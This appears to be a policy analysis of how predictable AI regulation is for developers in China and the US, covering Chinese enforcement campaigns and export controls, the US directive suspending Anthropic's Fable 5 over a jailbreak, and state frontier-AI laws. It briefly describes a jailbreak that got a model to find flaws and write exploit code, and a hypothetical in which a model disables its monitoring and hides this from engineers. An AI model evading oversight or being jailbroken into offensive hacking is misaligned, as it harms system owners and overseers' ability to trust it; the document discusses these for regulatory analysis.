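Chinese regulators often enforce rules through campaigns that concentrate on one problem for a few weeks or months. In November 2025, less than three months after the labelling measures took effect, the CAC announced action against a group of apps that had failed to mark AI-generated content. It summoned the operators, set deadlines for fixes and removed apps from stores. The same month it reported the removal of more than 8,700 items that used AI to impersonate public figures for marketing, and action against more than 11,000 accounts. AI was one of many targets, and Bird & Bird's list for the period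 also includes campaigns against smears of carmakers, sales of academic papers and abuses of live-stream tipping.

A nationwide campaign in April 2026 made missing filings an early target. A company that had ignored the filing duty for two years without trouble could suddenly lose its app, even though the duty had not changed. Companies that always comply fully face less risk, but many companies cannot be sure they comply because they may not know whether they needed a full filing or only a registration.

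The most important precedent is the campaign against internet platforms between 2020 and 2022. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021 for making merchants sell only on its platform. That July, the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after its parent company listed in New York. It fined the company about 8 billion yuan a year later. By spring 2022 the economy was slowing, and China's leaders were promising to support the platforms and return to normal supervision.

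In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that such swings come from how China's government works. Regulators follow the top leaders' priorities. While the leaders want growth, agencies leave successful companies alone, and bad news is slow to reach the top. Problems build up until the leaders change their minds. Agencies then compete to show their zeal and go too far, with little restraint from the courts. Investors lose confidence, the economy suffers, and the leaders signal that the agencies should ease off. On this account, a long quiet period doesn't prove that the rules are stable, because problems may be building up.

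China's AI rules fit parts of this pattern. The softening of the 2023 draft looks like what regulators do when leaders want growth. Assisted driving is a smaller example of the full swing in policy. The New York Times reports that Chinese carmakers expected the government to approve some autonomous driving systems in 2025 and had begun preparing to mass-produce cars with the necessary sensors. In March 2025 three university students died in a crash while using the assisted-driving mode of a Xiaomi car, and regulators slowed the approvals. For the carmakers, this was close to a textbook case of policy changing suddenly after companies have made investments that are hard to undo. But caution after a fatal accident is not unique to China, and one crash is not enough to establish a cycle.

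Swings may also be smaller for chatbots. According to Bit Wise, officials test these services before launch and seem to stay in contact with the companies afterwards, so problems are less likely to build up unnoticed than they were at Ant or Didi.

But the AI filing system has not yet been through a crackdown of that size. The CAC published its first AI draft in August 2021, in the middle of the platform campaign, and the rule took effect as the campaign was nearing its end. The generative AI rules came later. The good record of these rules covers a period when the government mostly wanted AI companies to grow. The small fines in the rules also don't limit what a crackdown could cost, because regulators can use other laws. Alibaba's antitrust fine, for example, was 182,000 times the maximum fine in the recommendation-algorithm rule.

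### The Manus order

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing the web and writing reports. The start-up behind it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. Meta, the owner of Facebook, completed its purchase of the company for about $2 billion on 29 December 2025.

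Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) dates China's first public response to 8 January, after the sale, when a commerce ministry spokesperson said several departments would look into the deal. In March the authorities barred two of the founders from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), ordered the parties to cancel the deal.

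The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes it as the first time China had reversed a completed deal under its security review measures for foreign investment. Those measures dated from 2021 and had not changed. They cover "important sectors", which is broad enough to include AI, and let the NDRC review deals that nobody has reported to it. A lawyer could therefore have known in 2025 that the NDRC had this power, but few people seem to have expected it to act against a company that had already left the country. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) and Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) treated the decision as a surprise.

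The rule was stable, but its application was very hard to predict. Officials also had a choice of tools. O'Melveny notes that they reportedly considered merger control, which would have taken longer and, unlike the investment review, required evidence of harm to competition and a published, reasoned decision.

Undoing the purchase was expensive because Meta had already integrated Manus into its business. In August, Manus told certain users to save their data before the company deleted everything they had created since the purchase, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus blamed regulatory requirements in some parts of the world but did not name them. By early September, Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

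O'Melveny suggests that buyers of strategically important Chinese technology may now want to approach the NDRC before completing a deal. This would make the outcome more predictable, but it could add months to deals that officials might never have noticed. A founder in Beijing who hopes to sell to an American company has to consider from the start the risk that officials will intervene. Moving to Singapore no longer removes that risk.

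### Export controls with same-day effect

On Friday 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public had until 15 November to comment, which is normal for a Chinese draft, but exporters had to start registering that same day.

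The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires a company to register before it sells one of the listed technologies abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign owner take control of it. The company must state the export's recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. The requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect, and it covers exports already under way. For example, a developer that had agreed in September to install a listed model on a Singaporean bank's servers in three stages would have had to register before delivering the remaining stages.

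The ministry had revised the same catalogue more gradually before. In January 2025, it published an earlier draft that covered, among other things, technology for battery materials and gallium extraction. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, the ministry began restricting those exports only after it finished consulting on the draft.

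In a published interview, a commerce ministry spokesperson called the 2026 revision routine and pointed out that the ministry had adjusted the catalogue several times since 2001, removing technologies as well as adding them. The spokesperson also said that most of the new entries had specific technical thresholds, so that companies would know the limits, and that the ministry had consulted the main companies beforehand. This fits a July report by Reuters, cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), that officials had discussed limits on overseas access to advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Those three companies had about three months' warning of a change, while smaller developers had only the press reports.

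The draft was also narrower than the talks had suggested. It does not cover technology that is already public or access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which is how most foreign customers use a Chinese model. Companies that publish new model weights would still need a licence if the model contains a listed technology, but the ministry promises to grant it almost automatically. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October, six days after the notice, a social media account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open releases and overseas licensing.

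The final list could matter much more for some products. Of the 40 technologies, 14 would be banned from export, including AI that generates and modifies malicious code. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would be restricted, so a company would need permission to export it. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. A developer that sells the same agent to a Chinese power company and to customers abroad may have to keep the two versions separate, and deciding that before building them would be cheaper.

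## What has changed suddenly for US developers at the federal level?

Federal AI policy in the United States has changed direction twice since January 2025. The Trump administration first withdrew the main demands the Biden administration had made of AI developers, then started making its own in the spring of 2026. In June, an order to one company took two of the country's most capable models off the market for 18 days, although no published rule had changed.

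### Withdrawn rules and chip controls

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 imposed few duties on companies. The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is critical of the administration, counts only two main kinds of regulation in the order, covering AI developers and cloud companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He had promised to do this during his campaign, so developers had some warning. But a company that had set up a team to write safety reports for the government no longer had to send them.

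The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide export rule, lasted only four months. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, days before leaving office. It capped chip exports to many countries and put the weights of some advanced models on the list of controlled technology. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* recounts. Much of the work that companies had done that spring to prepare was wasted. A company that had not prepared lost nothing, but it was partly lucky, because it would have had two days to comply if the rule had survived.

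The administration promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's analysis, describes possible replacements ranging from stricter worldwide licensing to targeted controls on places where smugglers move chips. A cloud company choosing a data centre site in Southeast Asia could not tell which to plan for.

The federal government also tightened and then loosened its limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it told the chip designer Nvidia that selling its H20 chip there required a licence, and in July it said it would grant the licences. It later approved limited exports of a more powerful chip, the H200. By then, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the Chinese government was itself discouraging Chinese laboratories from buying.

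### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar a supplier from military work. Anthropic had been trying to negotiate its contract for AI services on classified systems. OpenAI signed a contract for such services one day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

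Fortune (2026) reports that in early June Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected Anthropic's petition to change the designation. In August the administration was still defending it in federal court. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The dispute did not end Anthropic's business with the rest of the government, and on 27 October the company announced that it was expanding a partnership with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency.

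The designation also makes it hard to tell whether officials' next actions were a reaction to a model or to a company.

### The executive order of 2 June

The main federal actions of June and early July 2026 came in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary government access to new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
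| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |
| 8 July | News breaks that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

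The order grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House seemed ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited AI executives, but abruptly postponed it. Officials were arguing about how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) explains.

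The signed order also shortened the time the government can have with a new model, the term that matters most to a release schedule. The May draft would have allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

According to the Congressional Research Service, the 30-day window comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports often describe it less precisely as 30 days before public release, which may come later.

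The order did not define a "covered frontier model", the kind of model the process applies to. It gave agencies until 1 August to do so, using classified tests of a model's hacking abilities. When Trump signed the order, developers therefore could not tell whether their next models would count. The law firm Paul Weiss warned in July that the government might never publish the benchmarks.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* attributes US leadership in AI partly to the administration's refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". It also states that the section must not be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On 5 June, CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* largely accepted this and saw little appetite for regulating the industry. Three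 days later, Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argued more warily that the order rested on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking, a reading that soon looked more accurate than CSIS's.

### The directive of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others to look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, so it had already done much of what the new order asked companies to do voluntarily.

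At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter immediately barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the concern was about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and said officials had described the evidence only verbally.

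The fullest early account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, who had already left his post as White House AI czar. In Rozenshtein's summary of that account, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak that Sacks said made a "cyber weapon" operable. By this account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

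Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities, but reports that less capable models could find the same ones. The company's 12 June statement had described only the discovery of minor, already known flaws. It did not mention that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. Every other model Anthropic tested could also write such code, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, removing Fable did not take this ability away from attackers.

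Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), answered questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, but would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI, the Commerce centre that tests models.

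That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, it is unclear whose evaluation justified the letter. CAISI may have reached that view only afterwards, or officials may have had intelligence that they could not share. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions reports of a fear that a China-linked group could reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but those reports rest on anonymous sources.

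Commerce also did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. This does not prove retaliation, since Fable was new and officials had a specific report about it.

For other developers, the most serious gap was the lack of a threshold. In June, none of them could tell how bad a jailbreak had to be before Commerce would act. Anthropic thinks no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If so, every developer will eventually have a jailbreak in a product already on sale.

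### A request to OpenAI

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

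OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 since before the Anthropic directive. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and had not suddenly become stricter.

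Two days later OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration would approve customers case by case, using undisclosed criteria. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It also said that GPT-5.6 was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks.

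OpenAI got permission for a broad launch about 12 days after the preview began. The wait was much less disruptive than what happened to Anthropic, because hardly anyone outside OpenAI had started to rely on the model. But the request to OpenAI was informal, so the company had no order it could challenge, whereas Commerce had sent Anthropic its demand in a letter that cited legal provisions.

### How the controls ended

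Commerce relaxed the Anthropic controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

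Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). In return for the government lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell officials about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models.

Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, the company will give the government earlier access to the model and its safeguards. It will also assign technical staff to work with government testers and provide "significant" computing power for their research. Some of this builds on earlier cooperation, and Anthropic presents it as a constructive outcome. Still, Anthropic had little bargaining power while its main product was offline, and the "voluntary" access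 in the 2 June order had become part of how it got the product back online.

If a leading model has about six months before a better one replaces it, an 18-day stoppage uses up a tenth of its commercial life. Customers who built products on it lose those days too.

### How Commerce can control a model by letter

Commerce usually controls a technology by listing it in the Export Administration Regulations under a classification number, so that every exporter can see it. In June 2026, model weights had no suitable classification number. The Diffusion Rule would have created one, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but Commerce had rescinded that rule a year earlier.

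Commerce used an "is informed" letter instead. The regulations allow BIS to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement can take effect as soon as the company receives the letter. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and public rules frequently followed. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

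When a US agency writes a general rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them. These steps don't apply to a letter to one company, because it is not a general rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, also exempts export-control decisions from the federal law that requires notice and comment. BIS can therefore act on the day it identifies a risk.

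The letter also needed little agreement within the government. Kessler told Congress that it had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve a letter that creates a licence requirement. A licence application from Anthropic would therefore have faced more reviewers than the letter did.

When Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, lawyers could see that Commerce had cited two provisions. One covers military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Commerce applied it to everyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident and did not identify any military-intelligence use. The other, a section of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits the situation better, but it does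 not settle whether using a chatbot is an export.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a French tourist in New York who asks Fable to check some code receives only an answer, not the model's weights, design or source code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that treating a chatbot's replies as a release of the model would be "a considerable stretch".

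Commerce could reply that access might eventually give away much of the technology. A rival that asks a model enough questions can train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the deemed-export rule already excludes a similar case, object code, which is the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

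Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer might itself count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled hacking tool. Commerce could then restrict those answers, but it would still have to justify banning all the others. The House of Representatives, too, seems to have doubted that existing law covers remote use, since in January 2026 it passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled US technology.

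The export theory is strongest for people who handle the weights directly, including some of Anthropic's engineers. Rozenshtein points out that restricting them might have kept away some of the researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

### What a company can do about a letter

A company that disagrees with such a letter can apply for a licence, appeal or sue. An appeal goes to the under secretary who runs BIS, the bureau that sent the letter. The restriction normally stays in force during the appeal.

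The 2018 Act also rules out ordinary court review, in which a judge asks whether an agency acted reasonably and explained its decision. A company must instead show a more serious fault, such as that Commerce clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. Few such claims succeed. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the export blacklisting of a Chinese textile company because the company was unlikely to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers.

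A challenge to the Anthropic letter might have had a better chance. A company could dispute that access is an export, invoke an exception for software that is already widely available, and argue that a model's answers are speech or information that the government may not restrict in this way. A company called Legion Legaltech made some of these arguments in a lawsuit it filed on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

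Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. Even a successful lawsuit lasting only two months would have taken more than three times as long as the restriction did. Whether the letter was legal may therefore remain unsettled until Commerce sends another one.

### Is this a licensing system?

In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner argues that the federal government now has what amounts to a licensing regime for the most capable models. Officials decide which standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it. On Conner's account, this system came from the combination of the June order, the directive, the request to OpenAI and the later approval of GPT-5.6, and Congress did not explicitly authorise it.

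The order's text suggests otherwise, and the Congressional Research Service said in July that it stopped short of formal licensing. OpenAI calls its limited release voluntary, and no published rule required it to wait for approval. But Kessler's testimony weakens the case that the process is voluntary. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government had any authority to make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process.

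OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but did not go ahead until the government agreed. The model therefore needed a licence, if a licence means that officials control the launch date, as they do in China's model filing. But the US arrangement is much narrower than China's, because the federal government has shown no interest in ordinary chatbots.

A formal licence would also give developers things they lack now, such as published criteria, a deadline and a written refusal they could appeal. Conner's argument is therefore convincing for these two companies in June and July, but two cases from a few weeks are not much evidence of how a permanent system works, and both predate the framework that the order called for. Only a developer that launched a comparable model without consulting the government would show how voluntary the process is.

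### The framework nobody can read

A group led by the National Security Agency had until 1 August to produce the framework. It apparently met the deadline, but the White House did not publish the framework. On 5 August, De Mooy (2026) asked for basic information about it in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. CBS News reported in September that it was still secret, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

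The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, and then sued to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government at first responded quickly. By mid-September it had handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

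Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for cyber threats, the names of the "trusted partners", and records of the legal authority for the programme. On 30 October ONCD replied for itself and three other parts of the government, withholding all 30 records (60 pages) it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement in September.

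The government had to list what it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the list includes a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions that protect classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and internal or privileged discussions. It also withheld a May draft of an executive order on AI security that included officials' discussion of legal authorities.

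In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating developer may still share its models with foreign governments. The last of these could cause practical problems, since Anthropic had the UK's AI Security Institute test Fable's safeguards before launch.

Secrecy puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. Anthropic and OpenAI deal with federal officials regularly and can at least ask them what they expect. A smaller company whose next model might cross the threshold has no published text to show its lawyers. A bank that wants to know how likely its supplier is to lose permission to sell has no such text either. In China, even a five-person start-up can read the Interim Measures and the national standard.

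### The case for speed and discretion

Some critics of the directive accept that a government sometimes needs to act quickly. Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its guardrails failed. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern but may also have been misguided or disproportionate. Conner accepts that another administration might have done something similar. Even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided it follows a fair and transparent process set by statute.

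The argument for speed is that thousands of people can use a jailbreak within hours of learning about it, while a public rulemaking takes months. With advance notice of a restriction, attackers would also know how long they had before it took effect. Officials may not be able to explain the danger fully without teaching people how to exploit it.

Officials also have reasons to want discretion. A fixed rule written in January may cover the wrong AI abilities by June. TechSpot reports that the administration believed a staggered release of GPT-5.6 would let intelligence agencies spot threats before criminals or hostile governments got the model. At the July hearing, the Republican congressman Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

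These are good arguments for being able to stop a release in an emergency, but they are less convincing as a defence of this directive, which divided users by nationality rather than by what they were doing with the model. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could legally have kept using Fable, but a Canadian hospital's security team could not. The shutdown also hurt people who defend computer systems, as the think tank CEPA points out. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials are left with blunt tools because they have no proportionate remedies and no standard way to evaluate models.

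The need for speed also cannot explain why the framework was still secret three months after officials finished it. Officials have a reasonable case for hiding the test questions, because developers could train their models to pass them. Chinese officials can also ask questions that companies have not seen, but the pass marks in the national standard are public. The US government could tell developers which models it wants to see, how long a review should take and who makes the decision, without revealing the test questions.

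## Do US state laws give developers rules they can plan for?

California, New York and Illinois have published what they require of the largest AI developers and when each duty starts, while the federal framework for testing models is secret. These three laws are the closest US equivalent to China's published rules, and the companies they cover can plan for them fairly easily. Colorado also published a broader law, its AI Act, and gave companies more than two years' notice of it, but repealed it before it took effect.

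### Three laws built on one template

All three laws cover developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company therefore knows early each year whether it meets the revenue test. The computing test takes more care because it includes later training. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has exceeded the threshold.

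California was the first state to act. Its governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

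The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. The company must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. A system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a model, can serve as this report if it contains the required information. Nobody has to approve the report, so the company still decides when to launch.

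Unlike China's filing rules, SB 53 also covers models that the public never sees. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most of this text.

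| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Months between | 3 | 12 (9 from the amendment) | 6 (18 for framework and audits) |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
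| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large developers are subject to them. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the law's running costs. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so the requirement differs from a licence that depends on the safety of the company's models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

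Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model emerging among the states, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The first description is more accurate for frontier developers. The laws' definitions are almost identical, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises companies to start from the documents they prepared for California or New York.

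The drafts were less reliable for planning than the final laws. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of SB 53 that required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 so that the small AI auditing industry had time to grow. California dropped the audits, but Illinois will require them from 2028. A developer that stopped preparing for audits in 2025 has to start again. Chinese companies had a similar experience when a training-data rule dropped in 2023 came back for companion chatbots.

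New York changed its RAISE Act after the governor had signed it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment based the definition of a large developer on revenue instead of computing and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The text signed in December was due to take effect after 90 days, about a week before the governor signed the amendment that postponed it. Companies could plan for the changes because lawmakers had already committed to them, and the National Law Review published an analysis of the agreed version rather than the signed one. But a company that read only the statute would have prepared for the old definition and penalties.

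### Reporting one incident to three states

All three laws define a "critical safety incident" the same way. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from a loss of control or from someone stealing or tampering with model weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

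The deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours, starting either at that point or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

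Suppose that at 8 p.m. on a Friday, engineers find logs showing that a model has disabled part of its monitoring and hidden this from them. If the logs support a reasonable belief that a reportable incident occurred, the New York and Illinois reports are due by 8 p.m. on Monday. California's deadline would be nearly two weeks later, so it no longer matters much to a developer that operates in all three states.

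One procedure can satisfy all three laws. Within 72 hours of first reasonably believing that an incident has occurred, the developer reports it to four offices, because Illinois requires reports to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general. The report can be short, but it needs the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can send corrections later.

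To do this, the company needs someone on duty at weekends who can decide whether an event meets the legal definition. It also needs records of when its staff learned each fact, to show that it met the deadline. The decision will be hardest when a model has deceived its developer but harmed nobody, because none of the laws gives a number for a "materially increased" risk. A cautious company will probably report doubtful cases, especially since the states exempt these reports from their public-records laws.

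A fourth state with a 72-hour deadline would add little more than another recipient for incident reports, but a state that set a 24-hour deadline for every incident could force companies to redesign their whole reporting procedure.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's governor signed the state's AI Act on 17 May 2024. It regulated "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so it covered many more businesses than the frontier laws do. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May 2026 and passed it within nine days. The governor signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the old law was due to take effect.

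Critics had called the original law broad, burdensome and unclear, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The law's long notice period gave companies time to prepare but also gave opponents two years to get it changed. A distant start date can therefore make a rule less stable.

Colorado's replacement law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, and focuses on notices, records and consumer rights. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which probably required the most specialised work under the old law. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* told employers that had been preparing for June to plan for the new requirements instead.

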